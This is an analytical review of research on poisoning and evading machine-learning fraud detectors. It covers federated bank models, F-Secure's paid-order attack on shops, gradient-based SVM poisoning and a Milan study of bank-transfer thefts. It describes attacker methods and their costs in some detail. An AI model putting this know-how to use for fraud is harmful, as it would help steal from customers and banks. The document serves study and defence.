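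In the simplified calculation, this attack reduces the average update to zero when a third of the members are malicious, and beyond that the update moves the model in the wrong direction. Nayak found that accuracy under plain averaging stayed near its level without an attack when fewer than about 20% of members were malicious, but fell to 32% when 35% were.

A server can limit the damage by ignoring extreme values. Nayak's server sorted the members' values for each model parameter, dropped the highest 30% and lowest 30%, and averaged the rest. This raised the F-score under attack to 0.393. When the members also added random noise to their updates to protect customers' privacy, the score fell to 0.119, because the noise made honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart.

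Dropping extreme values can weaken a detector when fraud is rare. *HEBAP-FDS* (Mohan, Charitha and Sujatha, 2026) divided the public dataset's frauds and 50,000 of its legitimate payments among ten simulated banks, none of them poisoned. Plain averaging gave an F-score of 86.2%, but a version of the paper's system that dropped the top and bottom 10% of values scored 78.8%. With ten banks, this removes one bank's value at each end. If only one bank has seen a certain kind of fraud, its update may be the extreme one, and the server then discards information about that fraud that the other banks lack.

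Another option is to give less weight to unreliable members. *A Federated Approach to Scalable and Trustworthy Financial Fraud Detection* describes a system, *FedFraud*, that does this and reached an F-score of 0.90 on the card data. Its reliability measure would have to distinguish a dishonest bank from an honest one with unusual frauds, the same difficulty Mohan and colleagues found with extreme values.

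### Most attacks on card detectors use evasion

Recent work on card fraud has paid more attention to attacks that don't alter the training data. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, count only a handful of studies of any attack on card fraud detection. Their program learns by trial and error which payments a detector will accept, without needing a copy of the detector's training data. On the public card data, a neural network accepted an average of 93–96% of the program's first 4,000 attempted frauds. A random forest accepted fewer, 64–69%, when the attacker could control only a quarter of the features. Because the features are anonymous, the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker could control.

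*Foe for Fraud* assumes the attacker has full knowledge of a logistic regression model. Fok and colleagues reduced the model's recall from 92% to 56% by altering fraudulent transactions in the test set. Of the 36 altered transactions that evaded the model, 34 also evaded a random forest. The attack shifted every anonymous feature by the same amount, and nobody knows whether a real payment could produce those values.

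In a University of Virginia student project, Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar and Nathan Fogal simulated a game between a fraudster and a card company, using real payment data and a logistic regression model. Pitropakis and colleagues class the game as evasion. The fraudster cannot influence the training data. Only the card company changes the training, by preparing the model for the disguise it expects the fraudster to use next. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) reports that models retrained in this way did better than models that stayed the same.

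## Paying for honest orders to mislead an online shop's fraud detector

The card experiments assumed that someone could change the labels in a bank's records. A customer of an online shop can add labelled records just by placing and paying for orders. In April 2021, the security company F-Secure described how a fraudster could use such orders to poison the shop's fraud detector, and demonstrated the mathematics on a small artificial dataset.

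### True records with true labels

The detector in the example predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. It learns from past orders, labelled legitimate if the customer paid and fraudulent if not. The attacker first places and pays for several orders, using the same name, address and other details they plan to use for the frauds. Once the shop has retrained its detector on these orders, the detector treats orders with those details as safe. The attacker then places more orders with the same details and doesn't pay for them.

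The attacker placed and paid for real orders, so nothing in the training data is false. Only the detector's conclusion about the next order is wrong. Most clean-label attacks in the research literature alter the samples themselves. The attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) changes images so that a network confuses them with a chosen target, although their labels still look right to a person. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) therefore distinguishes a clean label from a clean sample, which is a record that nobody has modified. An honest order is a clean sample with a clean label.

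Such poison is hard to remove. *SAGE* (2026) notes that clean-label poison survives inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label, and a shop that checked its payment records would find every label correct. One defence that Calzavara and colleagues tested relabels a record if enough of its nearest neighbours have a different label. In a shop, this could mark paid orders as fraud, including those of honest customers who buy what fraudsters like to buy.

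Honest orders can also help the attacker before the detector is retrained. If the detector counts a customer's earlier paid orders, the attacker's account looks less suspicious as soon as the payments arrive. This is evasion rather than poisoning, because the trained model hasn't changed. The shop example includes both effects, but the experiment used no customer histories, so it measured only poisoning.

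### Guesses, flipped labels and calculated poison

F-Secure describes three ways to choose which orders to use as poison. The simplest is to guess and pay for orders that seem similar to the planned frauds. The attacker doesn't know which similarities affect the detector's decisions, so the result is unpredictable.

An attacker could also flip the labels of randomly chosen records. A customer might do this by paying late for an order already marked as fraud, or by complaining to customer service. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that complaints may start an investigation whose findings become labels. But customers can usually dispute only their own orders, which are hardly a random sample. F-Secure gives no results for guessing or random flipping. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reports that flipping 5% of the labels at random cut the share of fraudulent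 insurance claims caught from 88% to 47%, though random flips may do less harm on card data.

In the third method, the attacker calculates which feature values would do the most damage and places an order with those values. The attacker then pays or doesn't pay, depending on the label the attack requires. F-Secure tested only this method.

The training data consisted of 200 points in two classes, none of them real orders, with two features each so they could be plotted. The models were a logistic regression and an SVM with a radial kernel. The experiment tested two attacks: a reliability attack meant to lower accuracy on a general test set, and a targeted attack meant to get one chosen point misclassified. F-Secure calls the targeted attack a backdoor, but the experiment planted no reusable pattern.

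| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reliability attack | Poison points needed for one chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.5% | 53% | 21 |
| Radial SVM | 95% | 81.5% | 12 |

A second account of the experiment, Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, reports that the reliability attack used 100 poison points on each model. It gives a final accuracy of 56% instead of 53%, and calls the first model linear regression rather than logistic regression. The poison made up a third of the enlarged training set, far more than a fraudster could supply to a large shop. In the targeted attack, it made up about 10% for logistic regression and 6% for the SVM. Neither account reports how the targeted attack affected accuracy on other points.

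F-Secure concludes that simple models are more vulnerable to reliability attacks and complex models to targeted ones. An SVM can bend its boundary around a few misleading points and still classify most others correctly, which limits the general damage but also lets an attacker create an exception for one order. Logistic regression has a straight boundary, so it can't make that exception without misclassifying many genuine points nearby. The finding about targeted attacks agrees with the work on subpopulation poisoning, but the one about reliability attacks conflicts with experiments in which more complex versions of the same algorithm were easier to poison. F-Secure tested only two models on one tiny dataset, which is too little evidence to resolve the conflict.

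The blog post credits the research to Samuel Marchal, who had worked on shop fraud before. Marchal and Szyller (2019), in *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud using scalable categorical clustering*, analysed 6 million orders from the clothing retailer Zalando to find groups of related frauds, but didn't poison a detector. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, presents other work by Marchal and colleagues at F-Secure, which has a full project report but concerns a detector of unusual activity on computers. No paper or report on the shop experiment seems to exist, so outsiders can't check how much its results varied between runs. F-Secure also had a commercial interest in the threat, since it sells security products.

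### One optimisation inside another

The attacker searches for the poison that makes the result of training as bad as possible. Training is itself a search, so each step of the attacker's search contains a complete search by the defender. In the notation used earlier for training, an attacker with one poison record chooses its features *x*ₚ to maximise

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f̂*(*x*)), summed over the records in *V*,

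where *f̂* is the rule *f* that minimises

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*), summed over the records in *T* and the poison record (*x*ₚ, *y*ₚ).

*V* is a set of correctly labelled records on which the attacker measures the damage, and *T* is the defender's genuine training data. The poison's label *y*ₚ is fixed in advance. As before, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and λρ(*f*) is the penalty for a complicated rule. The poison does not appear in the first sum and affects the damage only by changing *f̂*, so testing a new value of *x*ₚ requires retraining the detector.

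In a targeted attack, *V* contains only the chosen frauds, labelled legitimate, and the attacker minimises the first sum instead of maximising it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a min-min problem because the attacker and defender both minimise.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way to avoid retraining for every possible change. An SVM gives each record a score *f*(*x*), whose sign decides the class, and the labels *y* are +1 and −1. The penalty is

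ℓ = max(0, 1 − *y* *f*(*x*)).

A record labelled +1 has no penalty if it scores 1 or more, a penalty of 0.7 if it scores 0.3, and a penalty of 2 if it scores −1. The trained SVM has the form

*f*(*x*) = Σ αⱼ*y*ⱼ*K*(*x*ⱼ, *x*) + *b*,

where *K* measures how similar two records are, αⱼ is the weight of training record *j*, and *b* is a constant. Records well inside their own side have zero weight. Records on the wrong side, or too close to the boundary, have the maximum weight. Between them are the margin records, for which *y* *f*(*x*) is exactly 1.

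The attack begins with a copy of a record from the class it is meant to damage, but with the opposite label. This copy usually sits on the wrong side of the boundary, so its own weight αₚ stays at the maximum. Moving it slightly changes the score of a record *x*ₖ in *V* by

d*f*(*x*ₖ) = Σ *y*ⱼ*K*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ) dαⱼ + αₚ*y*ₚ d*K*(*x*ₚ, *x*ₖ) + d*b*,

where the sum covers the margin records. The middle term is the change in similarity between the poison and *x*ₖ, which is easy to calculate. The other two terms depend on how the SVM would respond to the move. After a small enough move, each margin record must still satisfy *y* *f*(*x*) = 1, and the sum of all the αⱼ*y*ⱼ must still be zero. These conditions give exactly as many linear equations as there are unknown changes, so the attacker can solve for them.

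The sum of the effects on all records in *V* that have a penalty is the gradient, the direction in which the total penalty rises fastest. The attacker moves the poison a small step that way, updates the SVM, and repeats until the penalty stops rising. The steps must be small because the equations hold only while the same records remain on the margin. The method finds a good position for the poison, but not necessarily the best one.

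Biggio and colleagues tested this on SVMs trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In their example runs, adding one optimised image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Before optimisation, when only its label had been flipped, the same image did much less damage.

A similar approach works on logistic regression because the model changes smoothly with its training data. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) added 5% poison to eight datasets and lowered accuracy by 1 to 26 percentage points. The calculations took less than a second on seven of the eight. However, the attacker could combine feature values in ways that might be impossible in a real record.

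### Why real shops are harder to poison this way

The calculation requires the training data, the algorithm, its settings and its penalty function, which is white-box knowledge. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic and suggest using similar data instead. This in effect means attacking a surrogate model, as the bank attack also does. The surrogate doesn't have to use the same algorithm. Muñoz-González and Wongrassamee (2017) found in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that poison calculated for one algorithm can also harm another. But the fraudster would still need orders from a similar shop and a record of who paid.

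Biggio and colleagues also point out that attackers often can't control the labels. A spammer can send any message, but its recipients decide whether to mark it as spam. Honest orders largely remove this obstacle, because the attacker decides whether to pay.

The attacker must still turn the calculated features into an order that someone could place. Many details of an order, such as the payment method, are categories, so an attacker can't use a gradient to change them in small steps. Marchal and Szyller described each Zalando order with 37 categorical attributes. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) treats categories as sets of yes-or-no choices, which makes the problem much harder. According to Costa and colleagues, that approach could find the provably best poison only in toy examples.

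Features based on a customer's history are a further obstacle for the attacker. Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, explain that bank customers submit only raw transactions, from which the bank calculates the aggregated features. The same applies to a shop that uses customer histories. In theory, the most effective poison might be a record with an average order value of €80 and a largest order of €60, which no series of orders can produce. Even when the values are possible, the attacker has to find a series of orders that produces them, and each order becomes a training record with its own effect on the detector.

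The gradient method doesn't work on tree models. Trees use cut-offs, so moving a poison record slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the tree abruptly. Calzavara and colleagues therefore had to search by trial. Testing every combination is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels from 1,000, so they flipped one label at a time. Flipping 10% of the labels in a wine dataset lowered a random forest's F-score from 0.98 to 0.58. But their attack changes the labels of existing records, whereas a shop's customer mostly adds new records. They left correctly labelled poison for trees to future work. Using a random forest therefore protects a shop from the method in the F-Secure demonstration, but not necessarily from orders chosen by guesswork.

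A shop might also notice calculated poison, because the orders can be extreme. F-Secure found that the most effective poison against logistic regression lies as far as possible from the class whose label it carries. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) shows that an attacker can include the risk of detection in the calculation and get past existing defences, though its tests used models that predict numbers rather than classes.

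### What honest orders cost and what fraud earns

F-Secure doesn't estimate the cost of its attack. The attacker keeps the goods from an honest order, so the loss is the price minus what the goods are worth to the attacker. Suppose *m* honest orders lose *c* each, and the attacker then attempts *N* frauds worth *g* each. If the detector stops a share *q* of these frauds without poisoning and *q*′ with it, the attack pays when

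*N* × *g* × (*q* − *q*′) > *m* × *c*.

Suppose an attacker places 12 honest orders and loses €30 on each, so the attack costs €360. If this lowers the detection rate for €200 frauds from 80% to 20%, each attempted fraud earns €120 more on average, and three attempts recover the cost. These prices and detection rates are invented, but they show that poisoning would be cheap if a dozen orders were enough.

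A dozen poison points were enough to mislead an SVM trained on 200 points. Marchal and Szyller report that Zalando received about 300,000 orders a day, or 9 million in 30 days. Poisoning that many orders in the same proportion would take 540,000 honest orders and cost €16.2 million, not far below the €18.5 million that Zalando lost to organised fraud in one quarter of 2015. A targeted attack would probably cost less, because its cost depends more on how many genuine orders resemble the planned frauds than on the size of the whole training set.

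Theory also suggests a lower number. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) cites a result in which an attacker makes an error on one chosen case almost certain by replacing roughly √*n* of *n* training records with other correctly labelled ones. For 9 million orders, that is about 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error must already have a small but non-negligible chance of happening. The attacker must also choose which existing records to replace, and a customer can't replace other people's orders.

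A reliability attack makes less financial sense for a fraudster, who would pay for all the poison while every other fraudster shared the benefit. The attack in the demonstration also used poison from both classes, so the fraudster would have to leave some orders unpaid, which is itself fraud.

How many frauds one set of honest orders can support depends on how quickly the shop notices the first unpaid order. Marchal and Szyller allow 30 days to preliminarily identify unpaid orders, and say that an organised campaign typically involves tens or hundreds of orders. They tested a rule that groups orders with similar details and flags every new order in a group that contains a known fraud. It caught 26% of frauds and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate orders, although about two thirds of its alerts were false. Adding paid orders to such a group would not cancel the alert, because the rule depends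 only on whether the group contains a known fraud. The details that the attacker repeats to mislead the detector could therefore link the remaining frauds to the first one the shop discovers.

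## Poisoning a bank's detector through its own retraining

In the attack on bank transfers that Paladini and colleagues published in 2023, every poison record is a theft, whereas a fraudster who poisons a shop's detector with honest orders has to pay for them. The fraudster sends money from a victim's account, and if the bank's detector lets the transfer through, the bank stores it as legitimate and later trains on it. The fraudster then tries to take more from the same victim.

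Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano believe theirs is the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. The claim holds at most for financial fraud, because Wang and colleagues poisoned crowdturfing detectors nine years earlier. F-Secure also described its attack on shops in 2021.

The study uses online transfers from an Italian bank, not card payments. A card payment goes to a merchant, while a transfer can go to any account whose number (IBAN) the sender enters. Whether a customer has paid an account before is therefore a strong signal for the detector, and this becomes important once a fraud has gone undetected.

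### What the attacker wants and controls

In this targeted attack, the attacker tries to get the detector to accept frauds against a small group of customers as legitimate. The customers may be chosen by chance, for example because they fell for a phishing message. The simulation begins after the break-in, when the attacker can already read the victims' transfers and send money in their name.

For each victim, the attacker chooses the number, timing and size of the transfers. The bank assigns the labels and calculates the aggregated features from its own records, so the attacker can influence both only indirectly. The simulation fills in the other details of a fraud mostly at random, so it can match the victim's usual amounts and hours but still come from an unfamiliar connection and go to a stranger's account.

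This attacker drafts ordinary transfers and tests them, rather than calculating the most damaging feature values as the attacker in F-Secure's demonstration does. That avoids having to find real transfers that produce those values. The poison has to be a fraud that the detector already lets through, which limits how extreme it can be.

### Six kinds of knowledge

Paladini and colleagues describe what the attacker knows with six variables, and define the three settings by which of these the attacker has.

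| Knowledge | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning algorithm | Yes | No | No |
| Parameters and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Yes | No | No |
| Victims' past transfers | All | Some | Some |
| Retraining schedule | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the black-box attacker needs some of the victims' past transfers to calculate the surrogate model's aggregated features. Paladini and colleagues consider white-box knowledge hardly achievable because banks protect their systems well, but they include it to show the worst possible losses.

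In the simulation, the black-box attacker has two advantages that a real outsider could not count on. The attacker constructs aggregated features in the same way as the bank, and also assumes that the bank retrains every two weeks, which is correct for the detectors in the study's detailed results. Knowing the schedule therefore gives the gray-box attacker no advantage in those results, so the two settings are more alike than they appear in the table.

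In both settings, the attacker trains the surrogate on older transfers from the same bank. Banks don't share such data, and Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to meet and that the attacker's data resemble the bank's more closely than another bank's would. They didn't test how much a less similar dataset would weaken the attack.

### From one theft to the next

Each round of the attack follows the same steps. The attacker studies the victim's recent transfers, then drafts fraudulent transfers that fit the victim's habits. The surrogate, which the study calls the Oracle, gives each draft a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (fraud). If the score is too high, the attacker tries a smaller sum, and drops the draft if the sum is no longer worth stealing.

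The attacker submits the drafts that pass, and the bank's detector then classifies each one. If it flags one, the bank blocks the transfer and puts the account on hold, which ends the attack on that victim. If it accepts one, the attacker gets the money and waits for the bank to retrain before starting the next round.

In the first round, the frauds can only evade the detector, because the bank hasn't yet trained on any of them. In later rounds, the attacker raises the sums and the number of transfers, hoping that retraining has made the detector more tolerant. The study compares greedy, medium and conservative attackers, who differ mainly in how fast they raise both.

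The same transfer thus evades the detector and then, once the bank retrains, becomes a mislabelled training record. The label is wrong because the bank trusted its own detector, not because the attacker changed it. The same happens with fake reviews that a filter misses.

Romeo's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving poisoning attacks against banking fraud detection systems*, also describes poisoning as the gradual effect of undetected frauds on a detector that retrains.

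A white-box attacker can copy the detector exactly and submit only the frauds that the copy classifies as legitimate. The bank's detector will classify them the same way, so every fraud this attacker submits becomes a mislabelled training record.

### The shared boundary and the victim's history

A fraud that the detector misses can make later frauds easier in two ways. First, retraining on the missed fraud may move the decision boundary. All customers share this boundary, so a shift could also make it easier to defraud people the attacker has never stolen from.

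Suppose the training data contain 200 transfers similar to the one the attacker wants to make next, and 110 of them are labelled fraud. A detector that followed the majority would flag the new transfer. But if 30 similar, slightly smaller frauds have already passed and been added to the training data as legitimate, only 110 of the 230 similar transfers are labelled fraud, and the retrained detector would let the new one through.

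The second way is through the customer's own history, and it needs no retraining. The bank calculates aggregated features from the customer's past transfers, leaving out known frauds. It counts an undetected fraud as legitimate, so the fraud changes these features for the customer's next transfer. Suppose a customer has made no other transfers this month, and an attacker sends €500 from the customer's account to an unfamiliar one. Three days later, the attacker sends more money to the same account.

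| Feature | First fraud | Second fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Is the receiving account new to this customer? | Yes | No |
| Earlier transfers to that account in the past 30 days | 0 | 1 |
| Average size of those transfers | None | €500 |
| Total of the customer's other transfers in the past 7 days | €0 | €500 |

The receiving account no longer looks new, and the second transfer can look like one of the customer's usual payments. But the customer's weekly total has also gone up, which may look suspicious if the attacker continues. In its effect on the detector, this is a form of evasion because the trained model has not changed, although one could also call it poisoning the customer's history.

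These changes follow from how Paladini and colleagues define the features. Their six detectors share 20 features, 12 of which summarise earlier transfers to the same receiving account. The benefit depends on the attacker reusing an account, and the study doesn't specify whether its simulated attacker does. If every fraud went to a different account, each account would look new, but features based on the customer's total spending or on the destination country would still change.

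The study doesn't measure the two effects separately, but its figures suggest that the shared boundary probably didn't move far. Without a special defence, each simulated attack added about 55 to 200 accepted frauds to a dataset of roughly 476,000 transfers. In the one-feature detector from the first section, 200 false records among so many legitimate ones would move the threshold by only about 0.02% of the distance between those records and the legitimate average. A few dozen similar records could still matter where the data is sparse, as in the example with 230 transfers, and they would matter a great deal for one victim with only a few transfers a month.

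Lunghi and colleagues had warned that frequent retraining might give the newest data too much weight. The bank detectors do favour recent transfers, giving each one the weight

*w* = e^(−*t*/4380),

where *t* is its age in hours at the time of training and 4,380 hours is half a year. By the end of the four-month dataset, the oldest transfers still count about half as much as the newest. This increases the influence of fresh poison, but not nearly enough to make up for its small share of the data.

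Paladini and colleagues attribute the growing thefts to a detector that becomes accustomed to the attacker's behaviour. In their experiment, the attacker chose all the victims at the start. They could have tested their explanation by letting the attacker move to new victims after several rounds of retraining. The new victims' histories would contain no frauds, so if the attacker did better than in the first round, the detector's decision boundary must have moved. Another test would be to run the same attack on a detector that updates customers' histories but never retrains.

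### The transfers and the six detectors

Paladini and colleagues ran the attacks on 475,767 transfers made by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1.02% were frauds. Experts had checked the legitimate transfers by hand. The bank could supply only 627 transfers from real fraud cases, so the researchers generated the rest, about seven in eight of the frauds, with a procedure that banking experts had validated. The attacker's older dataset, from December 2012 to September 2013, contained 588,211 transfers, and all of its frauds were synthetic.

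The synthetic frauds imitate two common schemes. In one, a criminal logs in from another device with stolen details. In the other, malware redirects a transfer that the customer is making, so the fraud comes from the customer's own connection. The poisoning attack follows the first scheme.

Another Milan master's thesis, Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, describes what seem to be the same 2014–15 records in more detail. The bank had reported 606 frauds, about 0.13% of the transfers, so frauds were about eight times as common in the simulation as in its reports. The reported frauds averaged €21,320, while the average transfer was about €1,780. A detector trained mainly on such large thefts could easily miss one that matched a customer's usual spending, which is presumably why the researchers also generated frauds that imitate their victims' spending.

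The detectors use direct features, such as the amount and the time of day, and aggregated ones. Each aggregated feature is a count, total, average or standard deviation computed over the customer's transfers in a period of between an hour and 30 days. It can cover all of those transfers or only the ones with the same receiving account, destination country or internet connection. Paladini and colleagues selected 30 to 34 features for each detector from 174 candidates. The last two columns show how the detectors performed on the final two months of data before any poisoning.

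| Detector | Method | Frauds caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of features | 90.5% | 4.9% |
| Support vector machine | Straight boundary with the widest gap | 90.2% | 4.4% |
| Neural network | Two hidden layers of 32 units | 92.5% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | Vote among 40 trees | 93.7% | 7.3% |
| XGBoost | 32 small trees built in sequence | 93.6% | 5.0% |
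| Active learning | Random forest combined with an autoencoder | 93.7% | 9.4% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary records, so a record it reproduces badly is probably unusual. Training an autoencoder requires no fraud labels.

The false positive rates are high because of how the researchers chose the models. They counted each missed fraud as *k* false alarms, where *k* is the number of legitimate transfers per fraud, or about 98 in this dataset. They then divided the total cost by the highest cost possible and subtracted the result from 1. With this value of *k*, the score simplifies to

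1 − ½ × (false positive rate + false negative rate).

A detector's false positive rate can therefore rise by one percentage point in exchange for catching one more percentage point of frauds, even though legitimate transfers are far more numerous. Only one in nine to one in five alerts were real frauds. If the detectors had the same false positive rates over the whole dataset, they would flag roughly 21,000 to 44,000 legitimate transfers in four months. Paladini and colleagues point out that detectors that flag so many transfers are the hardest to attack. A real bank that couldn't investigate so many alerts would have to use a detector that flags fewer transfers, which would probably miss more of the attacker's frauds.

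Each simulated attack lasted two months and had 30 randomly chosen victims with different spending levels. The researchers ran each combination of detector, strategy, knowledge and retraining schedule three times and averaged the results. In most cases, it made no substantial difference whether the bank retrained every week or every two weeks. Weekly retraining should have helped the attacker if retraining drove the attack, so the result fits the idea that much of the attack's effect came from the victims' histories, though this evidence is only indirect.

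### Victims who never complain

In the study, the bank protects a victim only after the detector flags a fraud. Paladini and colleagues consider this realistic because bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. But customers also check their accounts, and many would notice several unfamiliar transfers over two months. Customers cannot report a theft in the simulation, so a fraud the detector misses stays labelled as legitimate.

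Even slow complaints would weaken the attack. Suppose frauds occur at a steady rate and every victim reports a theft seven days later. Half of the frauds since the last retraining would still have the wrong label if the bank retrains every two weeks, and all of them would if it retrains every week. But the bank could correct each label before the following retraining, so a wrong label would affect at most one version of the detector. The complaint would also let the bank freeze the account and remove the fraud from the customer's history.

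A bank could keep most of this poison out by waiting, as card companies do, before it treats unchecked transfers as legitimate. But the detector would then adapt later to changes in honest customers' behaviour.

The simulation also treats each victim separately. When the detector catches a fraud against one customer, the bank freezes that account, but earlier frauds that went undetected stay labeled as legitimate. A real investigator would probably look back through the customer's recent transfers and find them. If the attacker had used one receiving account for several victims, the investigator could also find the other victims. None of the detectors' features compare different customers' transfers to the same account.

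The simulation's assumption that every flagged fraud is caught favours the bank. In practice, someone has to review each alert, and most of these detectors' alerts are false. A reviewer might release a fraud that matched the customer's usual amounts and hours. The reviewer would then have confirmed a false label, which the bank might trust more than one from the detector alone.

### A stronger attacker with fewer victims

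Ventura set out to improve an earlier version of the attack by Francesco Monti, who later co-wrote the 2023 study. The thesis compares its results with that earlier work, so it doesn't show how the new attack compares with the published one.

Ventura's attacker controls more of each transfer, including the receiving account and the apparent internet connection, and partly controls the destination country. When the surrogate rejects a draft, the attacker can change some of these details as well as the amount. This makes the victim's history more useful, because the attacker can copy the victim's usual connection or send money to an account that received an earlier fraudulent transfer.

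Ventura also used a different surrogate, which averaged the predictions of 20 copies of LightGBM, a tree-based model, each trained on a different random sample of the older data. Ventura chose it over a bagged CatBoost model that raised fewer false alarms but missed more frauds. This choice suits a cautious attacker, who only has to discard a draft transaction if the surrogate wrongly flags it, but may lose a victim if the surrogate passes a transaction that the bank then catches. In the black-box setting, the surrogate used only 50 features.

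The thesis tested eight detectors, adding LightGBM and CatBoost to the six types in the published study. It also separated attacks that mainly increased the sums transferred from those that mainly increased the number of transfers. Ventura concludes that increasing the sums was generally more profitable, while increasing the number of transfers was harder and less cautious than expected.

Each attack had 15 victims, 11 who mostly sent money within Italy and four who mostly sent it abroad. The detectors were much more likely to flag transfers abroad. In several black-box tests, the support vector machine and logistic regression stopped every fraud against the four international customers, although logistic regression was among the weakest detectors against domestic fraud. With so few victims, stopping the fraud against one more of them raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points in the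 domestic group and 25 in the international group. Ventura ran each attack only twice, so many of the differences between detectors could easily be due to chance.

The thesis's introduction gives the bank's detection rate for the gray-box attacks as 0–50%, but the tables include rates of up to 100% for some combinations of detector and strategy. Some sums in the text also differ from those in the tables by up to about 4%.

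The largest sums are also hard to believe because the records contain no account balances, so the simulated attacker could take money that the victims didn't have. In one white-box test, the attacker stole €45.5 million from the 11 domestic victims in eight weeks, an average of more than €4 million each. The published study has the same limitation, although its largest thefts came to only about €34,000 per victim.

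In the white-box tests, Ventura's attacker usually stole several times as much from banks that retrained weekly as from those that retrained every two weeks. This is weak evidence that retraining helps the attacker, because the attacker also tries to steal larger sums after each retraining. If the sums grew by half each time, seven increases would multiply them by about 17 and three increases by only about 3.4, so weekly retraining could lead to much larger thefts even if the detector's boundary never moved.

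Romeo's attacker stole up to about 84 times as much as an attacker using the existing approach, but the bank was more likely to detect Romeo's frauds.

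## What the bank attack gained with full, partial and no knowledge

Paladini and colleagues ran the attack on 30 victims at a time for two months and averaged three runs. Attackers with black-box or gray-box knowledge took between €41,995 and €388,342. White-box attackers took up to €1,029,231, and no detector flagged any of their frauds. These figures come from banks that retrained their detectors every two weeks and had no special defence.

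In the black-box and gray-box runs, the detectors flagged a fraud against 53–91% of the victims, and the bank then froze their accounts. This often came too late, and the totals include what the attacker had already taken from these customers. The attacker's surrogate rejected about nine in ten drafts, and the bank's detectors accepted 49–83% of the frauds the attacker then submitted. Most victims could still be protected eventually because a single flagged fraud ends the attack on that victim. If each fraud had a 75% chance of passing, only 42% of victims would still be exposed after three frauds.

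The table gives the average theft over the greedy, medium and conservative strategies, with each detector's false positive rate before the attack.

| Detector | False positive rate | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 |
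| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 |

Across all detectors and strategies, attackers with full knowledge (white-box) took 2.8 times as much money as those with no knowledge (black-box), largely because they never lost a victim. They had to work harder against the random forest and the active learning system, where only 2–4% of their drafts got through, compared with 18–29% for the support vector machine.

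### Why partial knowledge added little

The average theft was about €190,000 with gray-box knowledge and €185,000 with black-box knowledge, a difference of 3%. The gray-box attacker took less than the black-box attacker against XGBoost and the support vector machine.

Since the black-box attacker had assumed the right retraining schedule, the gray-box attacker's only real advantage was knowing the detector's features. This added little because the black-box attacker had already found most of them. Paladini and colleagues list 25 features for the attacker's surrogate. Every detector used at least 18 of these, and the XGBoost detector used 23. The attacker had chosen the 25 by applying the bank's own selection procedure to the same candidate features, using older transfers from the same bank. An outsider who had to invent the features, or who had data from a different bank, might gain much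 more from knowing the detector's features.

The frauds were also similar, because the same artificial procedure generated most of the frauds in each dataset. The surrogate and the detectors therefore learned similar patterns of fraud, which probably made the black-box attack easier than it would be in practice.

The random forest was the only detector against which gray-box knowledge helped with every strategy. The largest theft rose from €65,107 to €105,473. But the forest protected only two to four fewer victims out of 90 than in the black-box runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Paladini and colleagues attribute swings in some of their other results to the choice of victims.

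In *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from the same Milan group, Biarese reran Monti's earlier version of the attack on five detectors. Against all five, the attack stole slightly less money on average with gray-box knowledge than with black-box knowledge. Ventura's black-box attacker also did better than the gray-box one, which Ventura attributes to the attacker updating its surrogate every week.

Partial knowledge can matter more for other kinds of attack. Biarese also tested the fast gradient sign method, which uses the surrogate to calculate the direction in which to change a fraud. Against logistic regression, knowing the features raised the average amount stolen from about €41,000 to €432,000. A surrogate with the wrong features can lead this method to change the fraud in the wrong direction. Monti's attack uses the surrogate only to accept or reject complete candidate frauds, so a rough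 imitation of the detector is good enough.

### Why the random forest lost so little

According to Paladini and colleagues, the random forest was the only detector that consistently protected victims from the black-box attacker. In the greedy black-box runs, the support vector machine lost 5.4 times as much money as the forest. It let through about twice as many frauds, and each was on average 2.6 times as large. The active learning system, which includes the same forest, lost less than the forest alone in five of the six black-box and gray-box comparisons.

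These two detectors also raised the most false alarms. In the black-box column of the table, the lower a detector's false positive rate, the larger the loss. A detector that flags more transfers of every kind will also catch more disguised frauds, whatever algorithm it uses.

Paladini and colleagues offer a different explanation, that "shallower" models such as logistic regression, the support vector machine and their small neural network allow the largest thefts. Their results fit both explanations. Setting the six detectors to the same false positive rate would have helped distinguish between them, but they did not do this. The XGBoost results give some support to the earlier explanation. On clean data, XGBoost ranked transfers better than the forest did, with an AUPRC of 0.82 against 0.77, yet it lost more than three times as much to the black-box attacker.

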